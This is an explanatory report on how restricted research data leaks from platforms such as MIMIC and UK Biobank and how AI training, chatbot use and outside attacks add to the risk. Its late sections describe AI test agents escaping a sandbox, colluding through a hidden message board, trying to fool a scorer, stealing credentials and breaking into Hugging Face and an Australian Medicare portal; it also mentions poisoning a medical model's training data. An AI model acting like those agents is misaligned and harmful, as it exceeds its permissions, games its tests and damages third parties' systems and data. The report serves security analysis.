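# Training-data leakage and security threats in scientific data platforms that feed AI models

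## Scientific data platforms and how their data reaches AI models

A scientific data platform collects research data from the people who produced it, prepares it for reuse and releases it to other researchers. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds several repositories of human genomes, and the Protein Data Bank holds the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Scientists set up these collections so that one expensive round of measurement could serve many studies. AI developers now also train models on them, which adds to the platforms' existing security problems. Restricted data can leak through people with approved access, break-ins or the trained models themselves. False or malicious data can also enter a platform, and a model trained on that data will learn from it.

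For years researchers downloaded files and analysed them on their own machines. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* (Dahlquist, Nelson and Fullerton, 2023) compares five newer NIH platforms that keep the data in a central cloud, where researchers analyse them. Both arrangements are still in use, and some platforms offer a choice.

### Open, registered and controlled data

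Platforms release data by open download, by registration or by controlled access. With open download, anyone can take a copy without giving a name. The Protein Data Bank works this way. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) points out that the bank supplied the data for AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Genome platforms also offer some data for open download, but mostly totals and averages. Participant-level data, with one record per person, is usually available only through registration or controlled access.

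Registration is a less restrictive way to control access. *Registered access* (Dyke, Linden and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard version for genomics, in which approval depends on who the applicant is, such as a genuine researcher or a clinician, and no committee reviews the particular project. Applicants prove their identity, attest that they meet the conditions and accept the terms before they receive permission to use the data. PhysioNet, a repository of medical data run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a strict form of registration for MIMIC, its family of hospital datasets. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, staff check that the applicant has a legitimate interest in the data, which typically takes one to two weeks. The applicant also completes a training course and signs a data use agreement. Every user needs individual approval, so a professor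 may not share the files with a class.

Controlled-access platforms also review the proposed project. A researcher who wants participant-level data from dbGaP, NIH's database of genotypes and phenotypes, submits a request describing the planned work, and a committee checks it against the uses that participants consented to. The collection is large partly because, since 2008, NIH has required the genomic studies it funds to deposit their data in dbGaP or a similar repository. UK Biobank also reviews projects, but copies of its data still appeared in online sale listings.

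The labels do not reliably describe the rules behind them. All of Us, NIH's national health study, calls one of its tiers "controlled", but according to the 2021 documents that Dahlquist and colleagues examined, the study approved the person through a "data passport" and no committee reviewed the project. Below, "approved user" means anyone who has passed a platform's checks, including PhysioNet's credentialed users.

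### Weights, training, fine-tuning and retrieval

A machine-learning model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training is the process that sets them. The computer runs a record through the calculation, measures how far the model's prediction fell from the right answer (the "loss", L), and moves each weight w a little in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

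w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size that the developer chooses, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. A language model predicts the next fragment of text, while a medical image model might predict a diagnosis. The computer repeats the step, typically on small batches of records, until the predictions stop improving.

Each training record changes the model's weights. Usually its effect combines with those of thousands of similar records, and the model learns a general pattern. Sometimes the model stores a particular record closely enough that someone can extract it, which is known as memorisation. The finished weights are an ordinary computer file, and anyone who has the file can run and probe the model without supervision.

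Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. A hospital team, for example, can fine-tune a foundation model (a broad model meant for others to adapt) on a few thousand discharge summaries. This costs far less than training a model from scratch.

Retrieval supplies data to a model without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, software looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's input. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) does this with a database of MIMIC-IV, the main MIMIC dataset. The language model turns a plain-English question into a database query, and the software runs it and returns the result along with the query so the user can check it. On 100 answerable questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 94% right, and a smaller open model running on a laptop got 93%. The difference between retrieval and training is important for security because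 retrieval stops finding a record once the platform deletes it from the database, while removing the record's influence from a model's weights generally requires retraining.

In this report, training-data leakage means disclosure of training data, or of facts about it, through a model or the process of building it. Machine-learning researchers often use "data leakage" to mean an unrelated problem in which test questions end up in the training set. This inflates the model's scores but doesn't expose anyone's records. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), researchers found this second problem in 57% of the papers on language-model security that they examined. When they added growing shares of the test set to the training data, scores rose almost linearly. Both problems can affect the same dataset. The terms for a clinical benchmark in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) require credentialed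 access because the files contain MIMIC-IV patient codes and notes. They also forbid training the tested models on the benchmark, to keep the scores valid.

### One patient's record, from hospital to chatbot

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team copied intensive care records from the data warehouse of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to MIT servers over a private network connection. The team also matched patients to Massachusetts death records using names, social security numbers and dates of birth, so the process began with fully identifiable records. The hospital's ethics board had waived informed consent.

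The team then wrote software to remove the 18 kinds of identifier listed in US health privacy rules, such as names and locations. A random number replaced the patient's identity. All of the patient's dates moved by the same offset, so the 2012 admission might now be dated 2150, but the interval between two blood tests stayed exact. Two programs scanned the free-text notes, and three underscores replaced anything either program flagged.

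The remaining data is still a detailed medical history, and someone who already knows part of it may be able to identify the patient. The scanning programs can also miss identifying information, so PhysioNet's licence requires users who find any to report its location promptly by email.

PhysioNet then published the dataset. Nobody can change a published version, only add a new one. PhysioNet's download tool also checks each file against a published checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file does. These measures guard against tampering after publication, but not against data that were already wrong when submitted. Platforms vary in how much they promise about the quality of submitted data. Dahlquist and colleagues report that BioData Catalyst, an NIH heart and lung platform, puts data through quality control but describes itself as a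 custodian that "cannot control the quality of data ingested".

An approved user can now work with the record in the cloud, which MIT recommends, or download it. After a download, PhysioNet has little to rely on except the user's signed agreement.

From there the record can enter a model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, used MIMIC-IV to build a model of intensive-care patients. According to *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), the documentation of three public medical models, MedGemma, RAD-DINO and TorchXRayVision, lists MIMIC-CXR, the chest X-ray collection in the same family, as training data. The copy used in that study held 243,334 images from 63,945 patients. So records that PhysioNet gives only to credentialed users have shaped weights available to people who never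 applied for access. This becomes a leak if somebody can recover records, or facts about them, from the weights.

Data can also leave a platform through retrieval and everyday chatbot use, because the record is sent to wherever the model runs. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) interprets the repository's agreement as forbidding users to send the data to third parties through online services. It still allows such services if the provider does not retain the data, train on it or have people review it. PhysioNet acknowledges that it cannot verify what outside companies do, and it strongly recommends models that run locally. Al Attrach and colleagues restricted M3 to read-only queries, added login checks and limited the size of results, but they had not yet tested those defences against an attacker.

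| Stage | How data can escape | How data can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and transfer | An intruder or employee copies records with names still attached | Someone edits the source record, or enters it wrongly |
| De-identification | Software misses a name; someone matches the remaining details to a known person | Faulty processing merges two patients or garbles values |
| Deposit and release | Staff publish a file in too open a tier | A contributor deposits invented or doctored records |
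| Access and download | An approved user sells, shares or loses a copy | Someone republishes an altered copy, and others train on it |
| Training and fine-tuning | Copies remain on training servers and in logs | An attacker plants records that teach the model bad behaviour |
| Retrieval | Records reach an outside company or an unapproved reader | A planted document steers the answer |
| Finished weights | Anyone with the file can search it for memorised records | Someone uploads a tampered model under a trusted name |
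| User's query | The answer reproduces a training record or a retrieved one | A false answer enters a new paper or dataset |

### Who does the damage, and what kind

An outsider, who has no account on the platform, can break in or query a public model for traces of its training data. An outsider can also post poisoned data where developers are known to collect training data, without accessing the platform at all. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) includes this attack among the threats to open language models.

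Identity checks and project reviews don't stop an approved user acting in bad faith, because that user has already passed them. This person can sell a copy of the data or try to re-identify someone in it. A careless approved user has the same access and might paste clinical notes into a chatbot or leave a data file in a public code repository, which may harm participants just as much.

Platform employees often have more access than any researcher, so BioData Catalyst requires a US government background clearance for all staff and contractors. Insiders can also be a threat at model developers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* gives the example of an engineer who adds poisoned training data so that the model writes insecure code. The engineer would have to get past code review, data audits and pre-release tests.

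Contributing false data requires only the right to deposit data, and platforms differ sharply in how easily they grant it. A committee must approve submissions to AnVIL, the NIH genome institute's platform, while All of Us accepts no outside submissions.

These people cause two kinds of harm. A breach of confidentiality gives someone information they had no right to see. A breach of integrity leaves the data, or a model built on them, different from what users believe them to be. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) separates the two in its survey of attacks, with exposed patient information and unpublished results on one side, and falsified data, tampered climate records and fake citations on the other.

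The separation is useful because the defences hardly overlap. Reviewing who may read a dataset does not ensure that its contents are accurate, and a checksum does not prevent a leak. Nobody can recall a genome once copies are circulating, but a platform can restore a corrupted dataset from a clean version if someone notices the corruption, which can be difficult. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of a medical model's training text with misinformation made harmful answers more common without consistently lowering its scores on standard tests.

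### Platforms built to feed models

Until recently, training AI was mostly a secondary use for data that scientists had gathered for other reasons. The US government now runs programmes whose stated purposes include training models. The largest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Department of Energy to use federal scientific datasets, which it calls the world's largest collection, to train scientific foundation models and build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). The department is to do this through the American Science and Security Platform, which is to combine its supercomputers with open, federal and proprietary data.

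The order's security provisions require the department to track where data came from, vet users, hold outside partners to uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity, and draw up model-sharing agreements. The order leaves open whether a model trained on restricted data inherits the restrictions.

One year on, the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) listed 297 research projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that the donors include Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures measure activity and donated resources, not how much sensitive data the platform holds.

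Parts of it are still under construction. Scientists are using early prototypes of the American Science Cloud, the component meant to make the national laboratories' data "AI-ready", according to the Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud*. Its developers plan secure enclaves in which data providers keep control over access to their data and its movement, according to the American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*. The department already runs AI agents across its laboratories, Dille (2026) reported in December in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*. Much of this work concerns physics, materials and energy, where the secrets are commercial or military and there may be no patient data to protect.

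The Bio Genesis Mission, which NIH launched on 22 July 2026, supplies biomedical data. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) put funding aligned with the mission's goals at more than $1.2 billion over two years. On 7 October, NIH (2026) announced that it would work with the Department of Energy and Biohub, a research organisation, to standardise existing datasets for training models that predict how cells respond to disease and treatment. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said at the launch that the programme had "responsible governance and data security from the outset", but gave no details.

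On 30 June 2026, NIH released All of Us data from more than 747,000 participants, including over 535,000 whole genomes and nearly 482,000 linked health records (NIH, 2026). The announcement does not mention AI, so it is weaker evidence of a training programme than the Genesis documents. Still, few collections would be more useful for building a medical model. Registered researchers work on the data through an online workbench, and under the rules in force in 2021 they could not download participant-level records. Nearly 23,000 researchers have published work based on All of Us data.

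## Misuse and carelessness by people with approved access

Like All of Us, UK Biobank tries to keep participant-level records on its own platform. In 2024 it stopped most researchers from downloading the records and required them to work on its cloud service, the Research Analysis Platform. In April 2026 sellers nevertheless offered UK Biobank records on Xianyu, Alibaba's online marketplace for private sellers in China. UK Biobank's investigators traced the records to research projects it had approved, and nobody had broken into its systems.

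The fullest account is a report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June. Its Oversight Committee wrote the report. UK Biobank describes the committee's members as three of its trustees, two outside members of its information governance committee and an independent security expert. The report is therefore largely UK Biobank's account of its own failure, though the Oversight Committee did criticise the organisation.

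### The listings on Xianyu

After an anonymous researcher reported one listing on 14 April, UK Biobank staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the study, from about 100 sellers. Most sellers offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to have participant-level data. UK Biobank's analysts compared the sellers' samples with internal records to work out which projects the data came from.

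The listing in the original tip-off advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes from their health records. UK Biobank staff approached the seller as a potential buyer and received screenshots of a small part of the data, which were traced to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The researcher in charge there confirmed that a postgraduate outside the registered team had used a registered colleague's login to export data and had put them up for sale.

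A similar case occurred at Tongji Hospital. The listing was too vague to trace, so UK Biobank asked its web-monitoring contractor to obtain an extract, which contained tables with a limited set of health outcomes. The researcher in charge said that a temporary employee outside the registered team had used a registered researcher's account to enter the platform, then exported data and listed them. The hospital reported that it had inspected the employee's storage devices and found no other UK Biobank data.

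In the remaining listing, the seller offered code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot that included participants' code numbers. The numbers matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The Beijing researcher in charge contacted the seller, reviewed the dataset and replied that it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank analysed the dataset and found that it had been supplied to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital and several partner institutions. This finding does not explain how code numbers from the Beijing project got into the screenshot. Nobody has publicly explained whose account the exporter used.

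The evidence that people used colleagues' logins covers two of the three listings, and in both cases it comes from the hospitals. The hospitals' statements do not make clear whether the registered colleagues lent their logins or had them taken. Either way, UK Biobank had applied its affiliation checks, sanctions screening and compulsory training to the account holder, not to the person using the account.

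Publicity about the listings prompted another anonymous report, about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank could not conclusively link the informant's sample dataset to any project, but it traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University. It demanded that the university get the data removed and explain its relationship with the company. When the Committee reported, UK Biobank was still investigating whether MUMDATA had handled or passed on more of the biobank's data.

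### How participant tables left as results

From August 2024, UK Biobank marked every data file it supplied as non-downloadable, as it had always done with whole genome sequences. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they need their results to publish.

Users could still get around the block simply by opening a table of participants on the platform, modifying it and saving it as a new file. The system would treat the new file as the user's own analysis and allow its export, even if it still had one row per person. UK Biobank's rules forbade this, but no software inspected the contents of outgoing files. UK Biobank believes that the people behind all three listings exported modified tables. The company that runs the platform monitored for unusual downloads, but it could raise an alert only after the data had left the platform.

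The gap was already known. In 2025, UK Biobank had agreed with the government and NHS England not to add records from general practitioners (GPs) to the platform until it had an output check, which was still out to tender when the listings appeared. Without that check, the platform relied on researchers' honesty to protect the hospital diagnoses and other health data already there.

The platform may not be the only source of the leaked data. The Second Xiangya project had run for several years and held data it had downloaded legitimately under the older rules. Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank sent copies to researchers on more than 4,000 projects, and about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running in April 2026. Outsiders also can't easily tell which projects should have finished with their copies. The campaign group medConfidential pointed out in its *consolidated biobank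 questions* (2026) that a decade after the first projects began, UK Biobank's website listed about 3,489 projects and marked only 40 as complete.

The Committee expects an output check to make another incident of this kind impossible. That seems reasonable for exports from the platform, but the check does nothing about a copy that left years ago.

### What the Committee could not verify, and what happened next

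The Committee acknowledged that it had relied heavily on what the hospitals and their researchers told it and had little opportunity to verify their accounts. It did not know who the sellers were, why they wanted to sell or who would benefit, and it warned that its understanding might change.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through these listings. But its contractor obtained an extract from one seller, and the Beijing researcher reviewed a dataset from another, so other people may have received data too. Sellers advertise on Xianyu but deliver the goods through other channels, and some of these listings mentioned Alibaba's Quark cloud drive.

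Alibaba removed the listings with support from the British and Chinese governments. When a few new ones appeared on 21 April, Alibaba removed them and then set up automated searches for any more. UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals from its data, though it may reconsider the bans on the last two when the investigation ends. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, opened an enquiry into whether a third party had committed a crime.

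UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone on 23 April, at the government's request, and terminated running analyses. The minister who announced the incident that day promised new guidance on controlling data from research studies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen the platform in early May. The closure lasted much longer than expected, and researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and paid projects that had stalled.

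In *UKB-RAP*, a later notice to researchers, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), planned to reopen the platform in phases from September, at first without downloads of results. Researchers commenting under the notice were still waiting in the middle of that month. The platform could reopen only after outside experts confirmed that it was secure and the public bodies that supply health records gave their consent, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* By 22 October, an independent security company had confirmed that the platform was secure. UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the health data bodies, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 13 November. UK Biobank also closed applications for new projects and aimed to reopen them in late 2026.

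The actions of a handful of people had therefore left thousands of researchers without access for more than six months. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that platforms must oversee how people use the data as well as review applicants beforehand. The Committee reached a similar view and conceded that UK Biobank had been too slow to police what researchers did with the data.

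### Patient data posted with analysis code

Many more researchers have exposed UK Biobank data by accident. Scientific journals often require authors to publish their analysis code so that others can check it. Authors usually put it in a public code repository, and GitHub is by far the largest host. A researcher who uploads an entire project folder may not notice that it includes the data tables the code reads. Notebooks, a popular format for data analysis, can also save rows of data that the code printed on screen.

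UK Biobank first found participant data in a code repository in 2022, according to *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*. It had the researcher remove the data and reminded other researchers of the rules, but found more cases as more journals asked for code. UK Biobank has since introduced compulsory training, a tool that researchers must use to check code before they publish it, and daily automated searches of code repositories.

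A Guardian investigation in March 2026 showed how often this had happened. It found that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, an editorial by Rocher and Morley in the medical journal BMJ.

The number of takedown notices is a poor measure of how many people the leaks affected. Some researchers exposed only part of a dataset, while one file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants. The notices also cover only the exposures that UK Biobank has found.

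AI developers collect public code in bulk to train models that write software. UK Biobank names Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, among the other places where its data have turned up. The same archive supplied most of the code in The Stack v2, the dataset used to train StarCoder2, an open code model released in 2024. If a developer copies a repository before UK Biobank finds its data there, a takedown notice to GitHub will not remove the developer's copy.

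There is no public evidence that any of these UK Biobank files entered a model's training set. Neither UK Biobank nor Rocher and Morley report that a model has reproduced one. Developers often filter out large data tables when they prepare code for training, so the 400,000-person file would be unlikely to get through. A few patient rows saved inside a notebook could be harder to catch. Since many developers do not publish their training data, outsiders usually cannot rule out that the files were included.

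The Committee's preferred solution is for researchers to have as few downloaded datasets as possible. If the data exist only on the platform, a researcher who posts a code folder won't post a patient table with it. A notebook written on the platform could still contain printed rows of data, so the solution also depends on someone checking the files that leave the platform. Collins has since warned researchers that posting participant data with their code is a material breach of contract and will lead to sanctions.

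### Whether anyone could identify the participants

The exposed files do not contain names, so much of the potential harm depends on whether people can be re-identified. The Guardian tested this with a UK Biobank volunteer, who gave its reporters information about her health. They correctly matched her to a record, and Rocher and Morley report that two easily known facts were enough to do so.

A rough calculation shows how a few known facts can single out a participant's record. Suppose 500,000 participants have birth dates spread evenly over 30 years. Knowing someone's month and year of birth narrows the search to about 1,400 people (500,000 ÷ 360). If one person in 1,000 had a certain operation in a certain month, only one or two records will probably match both facts.

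The searcher would also need to know that the person took part in the study. If one in 50 people of that age did, about 70 people in the country would fit the same description, and the matching record could belong to any of them. But long medical histories contain plenty of facts that only one person in 100 shares, and knowing one of these as well would leave fewer than one other candidate on average.

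Rocher and Morley write that individual records in datasets with common demographic and health details are often unique and open to re-identification, even when the dataset is incomplete. Under UK law, they add, the label "de-identified" therefore does not settle how much protection data need. The Information Commissioner's Office treats data as personal if someone could re-identify them using public resources and standard investigative techniques.

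UK Biobank disputes that the Guardian's test exposed a failure. Collins told participants that in 14 years it had found no evidence of any of them "being unwillingly identified". The Guardian's volunteer had chosen to share specific details about herself, and she intended to stay in the study. Collins argued that to identify anyone else, a person would need matching information from another source and would have to know whom it described.

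UK Biobank also removes or blurs details that would make participants easier to identify. Researchers do not receive exact dates of birth, the name of the hospital that admitted a participant or unedited clinical notes. They get locations only on request, usually as a square one kilometre across, or ten kilometres in thinly populated areas. UK Biobank blurs the face in brain scans by default. Except in identical twins, a genome is unique to one person, but it identifies that person only to someone who has a second copy with a name attached.

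Collins reasonably objects that a test with one volunteer who hands over her medical details cannot show how often a stranger would succeed. Still, relatives, colleagues and employers often know when somebody had an operation or a baby, and they can search a leaked file without that person's cooperation.

The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. UK Biobank's Committee describes it as fewer than one in 500,000 people over 14 years, but this counts only cases UK Biobank learned of, and someone who found a neighbour's diagnosis in a leaked file would have little reason to report it.

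Despite that figure, the Committee accepts that a "motivated actor" could re-identify a participant by combining UK Biobank data with public information, though not easily. This is hard to reconcile with the covering letter from the Committee's chair, which assures participants that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information". The Committee also complains of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on the subject. It recommends an outside study of the risk, taking into account what new AI models can do.

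Re-identification is possible, as Rocher and Morley say, though UK Biobank may well be right that nobody has re-identified a participant against their will. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely re-identification is, but the risk will probably grow as the records become more detailed. In February the government approved adding GP data, which should double the number of recorded cases of conditions that GPs commonly handle, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*.

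Rocher and Morley worry most about losing patients' trust. They cite Care.data, a planned central database of English GP records that collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out of sharing their data. They argue that if patients withdraw again, developers will train medical models on other countries' data, and those models may work badly for British patients, especially those from minority ethnic groups.

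Few UK Biobank participants have asked to withdraw so far. By 22 May, 276 of the about 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw after the Xianyu listings, and 158 had confirmed it. Many letters had gone out only that month, though, and the Committee found that hearing the news from the media first upset participants most.

### Records sent to an outside AI service

A researcher can also disclose restricted data by including a record in a prompt. The prompt goes to the AI company's servers, where the company may delete the record, log it, let staff read it or use it to train a later model. Only training can put the record into a model's weights, but sending it to the company can be a breach even if it is never used for training.

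PhysioNet allows outside services only on the conditions described above, and NIH bans entering its controlled-access genomic data into them. Neither can normally see what a researcher types into a chatbot from an office computer, so both depend heavily on researchers knowing and following the rules. The rules also cover de-identified records, which a busy researcher might assume are safe to paste.

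Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed a case from its own radiology research on 5 November 2026. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that the institution discovered on 6 September that people it did not name had entered patient information into AI tools for machine-learning processing, without the patients' permission and against its privacy policies. *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, dates the entries to 10 to 20 June, so the first were made almost three months before Weill Cornell discovered them.

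The data included medical record numbers, scan ID numbers, appointment dates and times, the names of facilities and doctors, diagnoses, treatment plans and past procedures. Weill Cornell emphasised that the data did not include patients' names, contact details, social security numbers or financial information. But US privacy rules list medical record numbers among their 18 identifiers, because anyone with access to the hospital's system can use one to look up the patient. These records were therefore less protected than MIMIC or UK Biobank data.

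Weill Cornell said it had no evidence that unauthorised people had seen the information or that anyone had misused it. It suspended the research, asked for all the data involved to be deleted and gave staff more training. Stempniak does not identify the AI tools, so it is unclear whether their providers kept the data or used it to train models. The case is therefore clear evidence of an improper disclosure, but not of a leak through a trained model.

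Similar cases have come from ordinary hospital work. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients in October after a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). At a mental health facility in Washington State, an employee repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that included patients' names, diagnoses and medication. The state notified the families of 12 patients there, and a second hospital reported four more.

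The practice is probably much more common than the disclosures suggest. 葉 cites a survey reported by the HIPAA Journal, a US trade publication, in which 40% of hospital staff had noticed colleagues using unapproved AI tools and 20% admitted using them. Using an unapproved tool does not always mean giving it patient data, so these figures don't measure how many records have left hospitals. In Washington, the two institutions told the employees to delete everything they had uploaded to ChatGPT before closing their accounts. Deleting the uploads would not undo any training the provider had already done.

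## Break-ins and other attacks from outside

Unlike the people in the cases above, who already had access to the data or used a colleague's, an outsider first has to find a way in. The best-documented example on a dataset hub dates from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models and datasets. During the incident, the agents used exposed credentials, badly configured systems, flaws in file-loading software and weaknesses in other companies' products, all of which human attackers also use.

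### Ways into a data platform

An access token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a username and password. Someone who steals a token with read access can open private datasets, and one with write access also lets them change or delete the data. Researchers sometimes leave tokens in files they publish. OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in describes how an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The agent checked that the accounts had write access and passed the credentials to other agents. The agents could then have altered anything those users were allowed to edit, without needing a flaw in Hugging Face's own systems.

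Misconfigured storage takes even less skill to exploit. Outsiders can copy the contents of a storage area left open to everyone, and can change or delete them if the settings also allow writing. Read access alone can be enough to gain further privileges. Part of a software store on OpenAI's research platform was readable without a login, and agents had left stolen key material there. Agents in a later test found the material and used it to make themselves administrators of the store.

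Attackers can also break into a platform by uploading a malicious dataset. Dataset hubs accept files from strangers and open them automatically, for instance to show visitors the first few rows. Some file formats can specify where to find the rest of the data or how to process it. If the loading software follows these instructions without checking them, the attacker can read the server's files or run commands on it. The attacker then has the server's access, which may include reading, changing or deleting other people's data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attackers got in through two flaws of this kind.

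Platforms also depend on suppliers, and a flaw in a supplier's product can give an attacker the same access that the product has. OpenAI's agents worked in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and downloaded software through JFrog's product Artifactory. They found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet. An agent also stored its own program in Artifactory under the name of a trusted one. The next machine to request the trusted program might have received the agent's version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. On a scientific platform, an attacker could use the same method to replace an analysis tool that hundreds of researchers rely on.

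### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated through a message board improvised inside Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been looking for a way to cheat, usually because OpenAI had accidentally given them impossible tasks.

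The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, in which it inferred from its logs that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their evidence on this point is better, because they had more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report, but they wrote that the report disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions.

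Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose credentials. After a second agent reproduced the attack, hundreds of others stopped their current work and began uploading malicious datasets too. By the afternoon one of them could run commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 dataset-processing workers (copies of the program that handles uploads). Less than 13 hours after first running code on a worker, the agents had administrator-level control in several of Hugging Face's computer clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they did this partly by stealing the credential of a shared account that somebody had mistakenly given full administrator rights.

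Hugging Face says that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. They also read some records of searches on the dataset server. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. According to noze, the agents read an internal database of the dataset service but did not write to it, and network logs rule out bulk copying. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explains that network restrictions blocked the agents' attempts to connect to Hugging Face's main production database, although OpenAI had first said that its models breached the production database.

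Some private data still got out. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive, split it into five parts and posted them in a public dataset. Another used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, and others copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The harm was small because these were mostly test materials for AI agents, but the same access to a hub full of patient records would have caused serious harm.

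The agents also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code, according to noze, but OpenAI's later report says that agents modified a private repository and proposed merging the change. The proposal triggered an automated process that ran the agents' code. Nobody merged the change, and Hugging Face checked that its published software was clean, so the companies agree that the change never reached users.

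Most of the reassurance about other people's datasets comes from Hugging Face itself. When Hugging Face published its timeline, noze pointed out that no independent forensic report had confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour and did not audit the damage. OpenAI's investigation offers some support, because it started from the agents' side and describes the theft of the same kind of material.

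Both companies had warnings. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them during the attack. At OpenAI, responders traced an alert on 27 June to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took that copy of the software offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. It did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it, when credentials among the agents' files turned out to match ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

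Hugging Face has since fixed the two loading flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which would have helped in July, when the agents did much of their work over a weekend. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens, though researchers could still publish their tokens by accident. OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had worked, and halted all use of the internal model that was mainly responsible.

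When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers. This also kept the credentials in the logs from going to an outside company. A health data platform would have even more reason to set up a local model before it needs one.

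### The Medicare statistics portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health data service a few weeks earlier, but the public did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public page, without needing an account or password.

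The government says that the agent accessed public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Officials also said that it wrote files to an internal server (AI Incident Database, *Services Australia* page). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

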